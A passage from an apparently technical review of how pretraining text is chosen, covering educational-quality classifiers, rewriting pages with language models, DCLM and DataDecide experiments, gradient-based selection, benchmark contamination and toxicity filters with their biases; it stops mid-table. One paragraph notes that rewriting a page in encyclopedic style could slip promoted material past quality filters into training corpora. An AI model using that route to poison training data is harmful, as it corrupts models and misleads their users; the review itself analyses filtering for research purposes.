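One of the pages was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", but contains the same information about the tea. Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so FineWeb-Edu's rule would keep the new version. The score of a blog post with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79.

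Some of the increase may be deserved, because coherent, clear writing scores higher under the rubric and a good rewrite can make a muddled page easier to learn from. But this can't explain the increase for the tea review, because adding a heading doesn't make it more useful in a classroom.

In another of their examples, a page advertising a binary code worksheet for teachers describes what pupils will do with the worksheet but doesn't explain how binary code works. The page scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after. This looks like the flaw that Wettig and colleagues noticed, where a text about education gets a high score without teaching its subject.

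Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, to find out whether errors came from the small classifier itself or from the large model it learned from. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that many of the classifier's errors come from the large model.

Llama's scores may well be too high, but the sample exaggerates the problem. The researchers started with the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then chose from these evenly across Llama's scale. Most web pages deserve a low score, so a page with a high score is more likely to be overrated than underrated. A sample with as many high scores as low ones would therefore contain an excess of overrated pages even if Llama's scores were right on average across the web.

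The experiment also suggests a way to get unwanted material into a corpus. Anyone who wants a model to learn from a page could have another model rewrite it in encyclopedic style before putting it online. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could use this to promote an agenda.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing web pages as clear explanations, instead of searching for pages that are already clear. Nemotron-CC rewrote text on a scale of two trillion tokens, using five kinds of instruction, including one to write in the style of Wikipedia.

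Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many such instructions under the same conditions. They mostly worked from FineWeb pages with an educational score of 4 or 5. A small language model rewrote the pages, and the team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The table gives the average over 12 benchmarks for some of the formats, and for web text without any rewriting:

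| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (from Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Wikipedia style (from Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages scoring 4 or 5, not rewritten | 11.82 |
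| FineWeb pages scoring 0 or 1, not rewritten | 8.83 |

Training on pages rewritten in Wikipedia style gave worse results than training on DCLM's unaltered web pages, but beat the unaltered FineWeb pages by 1.3 points. The style that raises a classifier's score is therefore not the one that helps a model most. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the gain over FineWeb is probably real, and a higher rating for a rewritten page may sometimes be justified. However, the experiment started from pages that were already highly educational, so it can't show whether a rewritten tea review would be useful for training.

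The rewritten formats that score best resemble the benchmarks. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about a passage, by 18.7 points in one comparison, which alone is enough to raise an average of 12 benchmarks by about 1.6 points. The rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Niklaus and colleagues say that general quality must be distinguished from similarity to benchmark formats, and they recommend using rewritten text only when it is mixed with original pages. Models trained on tutorials alone scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 for the mixture.

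Rewriting can also make use of pages that a filter would discard. The team turned FineWeb pages scoring 0 or 1 into tutorials and mixed them with unaltered pages scoring 4 or 5. The result was 12.99, compared with 11.82 for the high-scoring pages alone. Some of this gain may come from variety, because high-scoring pages cover a narrow range of subjects. Replacing the high-scoring half of the mixture with low-scoring pages lowered the result to 9.63.

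Rewriting text takes much more computation than filtering it. The team's final corpus, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens of rewritten text and took about 14,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Per token, that is about 75 times the GPU time Penedo and colleagues needed to score FineWeb. A larger model would have taken even more time without a clear benefit. Word problems written by a model with 27 billion parameters led to a score of 14.76, below the 15.31 for those written by a model with 1 billion.

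SmolLM2 was the most useful rewriter in the study, even though its text was often incomplete. The team examined 1,000 word problems from SmolLM2 and 1,000 from Qwen 3, a model of the same size. All of Qwen's had a separate problem and solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet training on SmolLM2's text gave an average score of 16.55 across the four new formats, compared with 14.49 for Qwen's. The team thinks this is because Qwen's problems were too alike. Identical words began 115 of them, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A rubric applied to one page at a time would favour Qwen's text, because it would miss the repetition across pages.

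## Judging text by the models trained on it

A developer can judge text without reading it, by training a model on each candidate corpus and keeping the corpus whose model does best. By this standard, SmolLM2's untidy word problems are better text than Qwen's tidy ones, because they produced better models. The quality of a corpus $D$ is then

$$Q(D) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(\text{train}(D, B))\right]$$

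where $B$ is the training budget, $S$ is the model's score on a chosen set of tests, and the expectation averages over random choices, such as the order of the text. The result therefore depends on the budget, the training method and the tests as well as on the text.

### The same model, different text

Published models differ in design, size and budget as well as in their text, so comparing them can't show which corpus is best. Li and colleagues, who built the DCLM classifier, set up a testbed called DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) in which only the text varies. Participants choose what to keep from a pool of Common Crawl pages that holds 240 trillion tokens in all. They then train a model with fixed settings and test it on 53 tasks, using fixed code for both steps. They may not use the test questions to select text.

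The testbed has five scales, so that groups without much computing power can take part:

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 GPU hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

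Raw accuracy is hard to average across tasks, because guessing gets 25 per cent on a question with four options and 50 per cent on one with two. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. For an accuracy of 40 per cent on four-option questions, this gives

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.20$$

The same accuracy of 0.40 on two-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or −0.20. The main score averages 22 of the 53 tasks, chosen because their results vary little by chance even for small models. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

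Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with different corpora and scales. One set compared types of filter at the 1B-1x scale:

| Filter | How it ranks or removes pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier | resemblance to OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | how confident a small model is that each word is among a few likely choices | 29.2 |
| Perplexity | how well a small model predicts the page | 29.0 |
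| AskLLM | a language model's answer when asked if the page is suitable for training | 28.6 |
| None | surface rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Classifier on embeddings | a linear classifier that uses a representation of the page's meaning | 27.2 |
| SemDedup | removes pages with nearly the same meaning as another page | 27.1 |
| PageRank | how well other sites link to the page's site | 26.1 |

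The best filter here was one of the simplest, while AskLLM, which runs a 7-billion-parameter model on every page, did only slightly better than no filter. Li and colleagues also divided the pages into five groups by PageRank, because well-linked sites might have better text, but no group did better than a mixture of all five.

The exact order of the filters is less certain. DCLM's corpus scored 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 in three experiments at this scale, so a one-point difference between two filters could be due to chance or details of the set-up.

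The testbed also shows that a text's value depends on what else is in the corpus. Wikipedia, for example, improves a weak corpus but seems to do nothing for a strong one. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, research papers, program code and answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The score rose by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 for DCLM's own corpus. Filtering the added sources with the DCLM classifier first did not help. Filtered Wikipedia lowered the score from 31.7 to 31.0 and filtered books lowered it to 30.6, which are small but consistent drops.

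### How the settings change the verdict

A ranking of corpora is of little use if it changes with every training setting. Li and colleagues trained models on C4, RedPajama (an open corpus that mixes web text with other sources) and DCLM's corpus under five combinations of settings. DCLM's corpus ranked first and C4 last in all five. Results from two other model designs also correlated closely with the original ones.

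The size of the benefit was less stable. At the 7B-1x scale, the DCLM classifier raised accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 25.4 to 29.2 per cent with one combination of training settings. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, it raised accuracy from 25.5 to 38.3 per cent. The gain more than tripled, perhaps because the models trained at the lower rate did barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe better text and better settings as largely independent improvements.

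Results also depend on how answers are scored. The testing program LightEval compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer, while LLM Foundry compares the probabilities of the answer letters. Models trained at the 7B-2x scale on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM's corpus did about equally well on MMLU when tested with LightEval, but the DCLM model was ahead by nearly 10 points when they were tested with LLM Foundry.

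This may help explain the conflicting MMLU results for FineWeb-Edu in the previous section. Li and colleagues reproduced FineWeb-Edu's published MMLU scores with LightEval, but with LLM Foundry all their models of about 1 billion parameters scored around 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A developer who used only LLM Foundry at that size would have concluded that FineWeb-Edu's filter made no difference to MMLU scores.

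### Can people pick useful text?

If human judgement is a good guide to useful text, filters that agree with people should produce better models. To test this, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random pages as good or bad for training. The pages had already passed the surface rules, and duplicates had been removed. Three people labelled each page, and the majority decided its label.

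People were told to judge how useful each page would be for training, and were encouraged to look at the benchmark tasks first. Examples of good pages included a recipe for noodles with mushrooms and a wordy article on whether to buy a travel guide. Examples of bad pages included the dial-in details for a prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock.

Two people agreed 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed coins. All three agreed on 281 pages, or 56 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses. They therefore shared some idea of useful text, but often disagreed about particular pages.

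Li and colleagues then measured how well various filters matched the majority labels, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter ranks a random good page above a random bad one. A value of 50 per cent means no relation to the labels. They compared these results with the scores of 1B-1x models trained on roughly the top 15 per cent of pages ranked by each filter.

AskLLM matched people's judgements best, at about 82 per cent, but the model trained on the text it chose scored only about 28.5. Several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31, although the best and the worst of them both matched people about 73 per cent of the time. On most individual tasks, agreement with people had no visible relationship to the model's results. Higher agreement was associated with slightly better results on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and slightly worse ones on SQuAD.

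This is good evidence against using agreement with people to choose between these filters. It is weaker evidence that people can't select useful text, because nobody trained a model on pages that people had chosen. ROC-AUC also measures the whole ranking, while the models were trained only on the top of it, so a filter could separate ordinary pages from bad ones well and still choose poorly among the best. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may choose pages that are too alike.

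Automatic scores also have a mixed record when researchers check them against trained models. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested them for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It scored candidate datasets in six subject areas and compared the scores with the results of models fine-tuned on each dataset. Existing measures of quality and diversity either worked in only a few areas or were inconsistent, with higher scores going with better results in one case and worse results in another. The most reliable measure compared the whole dataset with a sample of text from the subject. Its correlation with the results was above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, but no measure worked well for finance or law. These figures may not apply to pretraining data, because it is much more varied.

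### From small models to large ones

Comparing eight filters would take about 58,000 GPU hours at DCLM's largest scale and about 200 at its smallest. Developers therefore run most comparisons on small models and assume that the best corpus for a small model is also the best for a large one.

Li and colleagues tested this assumption with ten ways of preparing the text. Scores at the 7B-1x scale had a correlation of 0.838 with scores at 400M-1x, 0.956 with those at 1B-1x and 0.982 with those at 3B-1x. These correlations are high, but they come from only ten points. A few corpora that are much better or worse than the rest can also produce a high correlation, which is then little help in choosing between two good ones.

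Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested the choices themselves. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, with three random seeds for each combination. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's, along with versions that used different filters, thresholds and mixtures. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the largest ones:

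$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sign}(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) = \text{sign}(y_A - y_B)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $\hat{y}$ is the result predicted from small models, and $y$ is the average result of three large models. Random guessing would be right for half the pairs on average.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80 per cent of pairs, using roughly 2 per cent of the computation. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Many of these were probably between corpora of similar quality, where the wrong choice makes little difference. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most tasks could vary by as much as 2 points between runs on the same corpus, so in some pairs neither corpus may be clearly better.

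How reliably small models predict the results of large ones depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, small models gave useful predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' computation. HellaSwag required far more, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, nothing beat a trivial prediction except partly trained versions of the large models. A developer who relies on small models will therefore tend to choose text that helps with skills small models can already show.

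Part of the problem is that accuracy doesn't measure gradual progress. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.40. If better text raises the right answer to 0.25 and leaves the wrong one at 0.40, the model still gets the question wrong. Magnusson and colleagues found that measuring the probability of the right answer, instead of counting right answers, often gave better predictions. With this change, results from small models identified the right corpus over 80 per cent of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01 per cent of the large models' computation.

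The same study also tested eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to the largest. In principle, this can detect a corpus that gives worse results at small sizes but improves faster as models grow. For the same amount of computation, none of the eight methods was better at picking the better corpus than ranking the corpora at one small size.

A model with 1 billion parameters is itself small, and the study can't show whether the same choices hold for models a hundred times larger. The problem is harder when developers use proxy models to set the proportions of a mixture, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the result must carry over from tested mixtures to untested ones as well as from small models to large ones. With RegMix, one of the methods they review, the rankings of mixtures were stable at the sizes tested. Another, AutoScale, is based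 on the assumption that the best mixture changes with the number of training tokens, and is designed to predict how. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither method guarantees a good choice outside the conditions tested.

### Estimating the effect of one page

Developers can compare whole corpora by training models on them, but they can't measure the value of a single page this way. If a developer trained one model with the bus driver's 700-word post and another without it, the post's effect would be far too small to distinguish from the random differences between runs. The developer can instead estimate the effect of one training step.

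A model's gradient on a text is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope shows how fast the loss on that text would rise if the parameter increased slightly. In its simplest form, a training step on page $x$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a short distance in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_x, \qquad g_x = \nabla \ell(x; \theta)$$

where $\ell(x; \theta)$ is the loss on the page and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the developer wants to lower the loss $L$ on some target text, such as a set of science questions, and let $g_T$ be the gradient of $L$. For a small step, the change in the target loss is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

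$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + g_T \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L(\theta) - \eta\, g_T \cdot g_x$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training on a page lowers the target loss if the page's gradient points in a similar direction to the target's gradient.

For an invented model with only two parameters, let $g_T = (2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$:

| Page | Gradient | Product with $g_T$ | Change in target loss |
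|---|---|---|---|
| Physics explanation | (3, 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | −0.07 |
| Poem | (−1, 2) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Keyword list | (−2, 1) | 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3 | +0.03 |

Training on the poem changes the model about as much as training on the keyword list does, but in a direction that doesn't affect its performance on the science questions. With a different target, the poem could score highest of the three.

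The formula holds only for one small step. In another invented case, the model has a single parameter, and the target loss and the loss on a page are both $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Training starts at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The formula predicts that one step on the page will lower the target loss by 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.095. For ten steps, each on a copy of the page, the predictions add up to a fall of 1.0, which is impossible because the loss started at only 0.5. The actual fall is 0.44. Adding up scores calculated at one point in training therefore overstates the combined value of pages that teach the same thing.

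Xu and colleagues raise the same problem for gradient scores in later stages of training, and add that the ranking of examples can change as the model learns. Recalculating the scores deals with this but takes more compute. Calculating a page's gradient takes about as much compute as training on the page, so scoring a whole corpus with the full-size model would use more compute than the filter could save.

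Researchers have tried several ways around these limits. According to Xu and colleagues, GREATS selects pages during training, choosing at each step the batch that should lower the target loss most. OPUS replaces the raw gradient with the change the training algorithm would make to the model. Other methods also measure how the gradient changes. One of them, PDS, trains a small model to predict the resulting scores and uses it to rate the rest of the corpus with less computation.

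DsDm, by Engstrom and colleagues, estimates the effect of a page on the finished model instead of on the next step. It uses a datamodel, which predicts a model's performance on the target task from the list of examples in its training set. In the simplest version, every example has a fixed weight, and the prediction for a training set $T$ is

$$\hat{S}(T) = b + \sum_{x \in T} w_x$$

where $b$ is a constant. The developer then selects the examples with the largest weights. The simple version still can't represent repetition, since a tenth similar page adds as much as the first, but the weights concern what a model learns from an example and not the example's wording. This was the reason for the comparison with resemblance filters described earlier, in which text chosen to look like the target task didn't consistently beat random text.

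### Comparing models that already exist

PreSelect, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues also describe, uses a set of existing models with known abilities. It measures their loss on each page and favours pages on which the losses best predict the models' benchmark results. Here is an invented example with three models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 40 | 50 | 60 |
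| Loss on page A | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Loss on page B | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Models that do better on the benchmarks also predict page A better, so predicting it seems to require the abilities that the benchmarks measure. Losses on page B are only weakly related to those abilities, so PreSelect would rank page B lower.

This method can underrate good text that successful models happen to have been trained on very little. For example, Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb-Edu model did better on exam questions than their FineWeb model but predicted Reddit posts worse. If the method used only these two models and measured ability by those questions, it would rank Reddit posts low whatever they contained, probably including the bus driver's post.

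Benchmark-targeted ranking, the method described earlier from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, compares pages directly with benchmark questions, so it needs neither gradients nor a set of existing models. But the researchers chose text to suit the same tests they then used to measure its quality. The large saving in computation therefore shows how well the method reaches its target, and a developer with different aims would need a different target.

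AttentionInfluence, another method in Xu's survey, scores pages without using a benchmark. It switches off the parts of a small model that retrieve information from earlier in a text, and gives high scores to the pages where this raises the loss most. Scores from a 1.3-billion-parameter model were useful for training a 7-billion-parameter one. Someone still has to choose the tests that show whether the selected text is useful.

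Xu and colleagues find that rules and separate scoring models are still the standard way to build large open corpora, because they take less compute than methods that measure how the text affects the model being trained.

### When the benchmark decides what is good

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute Inria trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They chose text for its accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness rather than for benchmark results. To do this, they had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality by these criteria, then trained a small classifier on the labels.

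At first this seemed to cost nothing. In a test of English corpora with 1.5-billion-parameter models and 50 billion tokens, the top 10 per cent of pages by the team's classifier did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on an average of five benchmarks. The finished models lagged further behind than the team had expected, especially on HellaSwag and MMLU. These are results for the version called Young, for Olmo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) and for a third model, Garlic, which the team deliberately trained on test questions:

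| | Young, 8B | Olmo 2, 7B | Garlic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 72.5 | 81.7 | 74.5 |
| MMLU | 51.9 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Average of six English benchmarks | 68.0 | 77.7 | 74.0 |
| Average of four French benchmarks | 65.3 | 55.5 | 64.1 |

The models ranked differently when the team tested their writing. The team gave them the openings of stories, financial news, book summaries and research abstracts, and used Llama 3.3 70B to grade the continuations for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model received higher grades than its competitors on both French collections. It also received higher grades than Olmo 2 and Llama 3.1 on research abstracts, although it scored lower on science benchmarks. Godey and colleagues conclude that choosing well-written training text improves a model's writing but leads to weak benchmark results.

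That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Gaperon had far more French text than Olmo 2, which alone could explain the French results. Olmo 2 also trained on more tokens, and Godey and colleagues list other choices that might have lowered Gaperon's scores, such as the numerical precision used in training and adding instructions and answers too early. One Llama model defined good text for the classifier and a closely related one judged the writing, so the judgments may only reflect a bias the two models share.

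Some of the benchmark gap may reflect which websites a corpus contains. HellaSwag takes its passages from video captions and from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Olmo 2's smallest model beat Gaperon's by 11 points on the captions and by 19 on wikiHow. For 19 per cent of the wikiHow questions, Olmo 2's training text contained the end of the prompt followed by the correct answer. Olmo 2 scored 4 points higher on these than on wikiHow questions overall, but several models with other training data also scored 2 or 3 points higher, so these questions may be slightly easier.

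#### Filters that favour test questions

A filter chosen for its benchmark results may also keep more pages that contain benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 questions, with answers, from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science) into 99,965 ordinary web pages, then ranked all of them with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 per cent. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently, while their own Gaperon classifier did not rank them noticeably higher than ordinary pages.

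DCLM's question-and-answer examples and FineWeb-Edu's school-teaching rubric both tend to favour text that looks like an exam with solutions. If a filter keeps only the top 5 per cent of a corpus's pages, including every leaked question, the questions' share of the corpus rises twentyfold. With DCLM's usual 10 per cent, it rises tenfold. The experiment used only 35 questions, each on its own page. On a real website, a leaked question might share a page with menus or other text that lowers the page's score.

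The team also searched for MMLU questions in the training text of two generations of Olmo. They found exact matches for 1 per cent of the questions in the first and 24 per cent in the second, which uses DCLM's corpus. The two corpora differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole increase. Some matches are meaningless, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could come from any test.

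Models do better on the matched questions, but this is poor evidence of memorization. Olmo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on them than on the others, and so did Gaperon's Young model, which was trained on different text. The matched questions may be easier, or copies of them may have spread so widely that every web corpus contains some.

To test more directly whether contamination had raised DCLM's scores, Li and colleagues searched the corpus for pages with both a benchmark question and one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained a new model at the 7B-2x scale. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 per cent on HellaSwag. The search would have missed reworded questions, but the result makes it unlikely that exact copies explain DCLM's lead on these two benchmarks.

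#### Training on the test

If good text is whatever raises a model's benchmark score, the best text might be the benchmark itself. Godey and colleagues tried this openly with Garlic, mixing benchmark test questions and answers into the last stage of training. In the 24-billion-parameter version, MMLU accuracy rose from 52.2 to 79.8 per cent.

Test questions had to make up 16 per cent of the mixture before the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the average score of Qwen 2, a model of similar size. The team suggests that so many were needed because the rest of the text kept the model from memorizing the answers. Even with test questions at up to half of the mixture, grades for the writing's coherence, style and originality fell by only about half a point on a five-point scale, and grades for grammar hardly changed.

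New benchmarks would not necessarily expose such a model. Accuracy rose from 39.4 to 56.3 per cent on CareQA, a medical test that the team had left out of the training text, but changed by less than 2 points on three other unseen tests. The gain on CareQA could come from medical questions in the benchmarks included in the training text or from practice with the format, and the experiment can't separate the two.

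Godey and colleagues did not remove benchmark questions from the training text of their other models either. They planned to compare those models with others whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly or had not published their data, and they were unsure whether being the only ones to remove the questions would be in their interest.

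## Filters for harmful content

A quality filter removes text that would teach a model little, while a filter for harmful content removes text that would teach it something harmful, such as insults or instructions for making a weapon. A page can fail either filter and pass the other. For example, a quality filter may keep a well-edited racist essay and remove a garbled but harmless list of tyre sizes.

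Developers often combine filters for quality with filters for harmful content. The rules that remove menus and placeholder text from C4 also include a list of banned words, and CuraWeb's ratings cover safety as well as coherence and completeness. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the Dolma corpus, separates "quality" filters from "content" filters, but notes that toxicity, like quality, has no single definition.

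Text that scores high for quality can also score high for toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored the quality of documents in C4 and The Pile with a classifier that measures how closely text resembles Wikipedia and books. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment obscene, insulting or threatening. Documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books may explain this, because they are well edited but contain more swearing and sex than the other sources.

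*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, sorts the methods for removing harmful text into eight strategies. The best-documented strategies use either lists or classifiers.

### Word lists

C4's filter works in three steps:

1. A program splits the page into words.
2. It looks up each word in a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".
3. If it finds a single match, it drops the whole page.

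If the bus driver's post included the sentence "The council's survey asked passengers for their age, sex and postcode," the filter would remove all 700 words from C4 because "sex" is on the list. It would not remove a post for saying "Those people are vermin," because none of those words is on the list.

The list's compilers wanted to keep these words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A false match removes a whole page from C4, but only one suggestion from the search engine. The filter is also more likely to remove long pages. If every 100 words had a 1 per cent chance of containing a listed word, it would drop about 7 per cent of 700-word posts and 99 per cent of 50,000-word books.

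Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the first thorough audit of the list in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, comparing C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8 per cent) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 per cent), so the pages it removed were, on average, more than three times as long as those it kept.

They then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69 per cent may have contained slurs, which the list also targets, but many of these pages were plainly not what the filter was meant to remove.

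The word list was more likely to remove pages with terms for sexual orientation than pages with terms for gender, race or religion. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The rest of the sample was the kind of content the list was meant to remove. The list also removed text in some dialects far more often than text in standard English. The researchers advise against using word lists to filter web text at all.

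Such a list can also miss harmful pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found toxic language in 0.01 per cent of documents in the finished C4 when it used a different word list, but in 5.75 per cent when it used a classifier. The classifier's figure could be too high, because a whole document counted as toxic if one sentence was flagged.

A list can also contain web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using a blocklist of about 3.7 million adult addresses for the 2022 version of OSCAR. Schools use the same list to control internet access. Because the list contains addresses, a medical page on a medical site isn't flagged for the words it contains. But the list includes some sites that host users' posts, so a harmless post can be flagged because of other posts on the same site.

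### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier weighs all the words in a passage instead of reacting to one. The Dolma team used this procedure:

1. They took Jigsaw's collection of online comments with labels for toxicity, and trained two fastText classifiers on it, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content.
2. A program split each web page into sentences.
3. Both classifiers gave every sentence a score between 0 and 1.
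4. The program deleted any sentence with a score above the threshold and kept the rest of the page.

The sentence about the survey is more likely to be kept here, because "age" and "postcode" rarely occur in abuse. If the classifier flagged it by mistake, the post would lose only that sentence.

At a threshold of 0.4, the team's filters removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text. At 0.0004, they removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent, and models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the remaining text generally did better on benchmarks. This result is odd if the filters measure toxicity, since the classifier rates a sentence that scores 0.001 as almost certainly harmless. A slightly raised score may instead mark text that reads like an online comment, in which case the stricter setting accidentally worked as a quality filter.

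Dolma nevertheless uses a threshold of 0.4. Its filters for quality, content and duplicates mostly removed different text, so the losses added up, and the stricter threshold would have left the corpus too small.

Other developers use larger classifiers. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a neural model trained on 320,000 of Jigsaw's examples. Its developers wanted it to reproduce Perspective API's scores, so they tested how closely the two agreed on 50,000 web documents. This test can't detect errors that both programs make. Perspective API is known to mark some neutral text as toxic, and Longpre and colleagues point out that its training data reflects the values of the people who labelled it.

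### Four filters on the same sentences

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each filter flagged:

| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
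| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit forums | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

C4's list flagged mentions of transgender people far more often than mentions of cisgender people. Hatebase flagged mentions of cisgender people more often, because its slurs are mostly racist and misogynist and don't include terms for transgender people. Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of the two groups at almost the same rate. The bias therefore depends on the filter, and a developer can avoid much of it by choosing a different one.

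According to the paper's method section, the sample contains only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages are not rates for the web as a whole. But the four rates for cisgender people add up to 77 per cent, and they would add up to at least 100 if every sentence had been flagged. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the levels.

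The differences in flag rates could arise because the list penalises harmless sentences about transgender people, or because pornographic pages mention transgender people more often. The flag rates alone aren't enough to tell which. C4's list also flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mention Central Americans, a rate so high that most of those sentences may have come from one type of page.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, considering the harm that either choice could do. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, explained how doctors examine warts. The students also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

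The two students agreed on 85 per cent of their decisions, but both kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which follows from the paper's figures of 85 per cent for observed agreement and 0.46 for kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a kappa of 0.46 means the students often differed on the difficult cases.

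The 88.5 per cent is not the filters' error rate in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. Two students also can't represent the range of views on what is harmful, and a sentence can look harmless when the rest of its page isn't. Still, unless the students' views were very unusual, most of the flagged sentences in this sample didn't deserve removal.

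### What the filters do to a model

Longpre and colleagues measured the effects on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They began with a version of C4 made without the word list, applied one filter at a time, and trained a model on what was left. They then measured how often the model continued a prompt with toxic text, and, after further training on each task, how well it recognised toxic text and answered questions. These are percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text:

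| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
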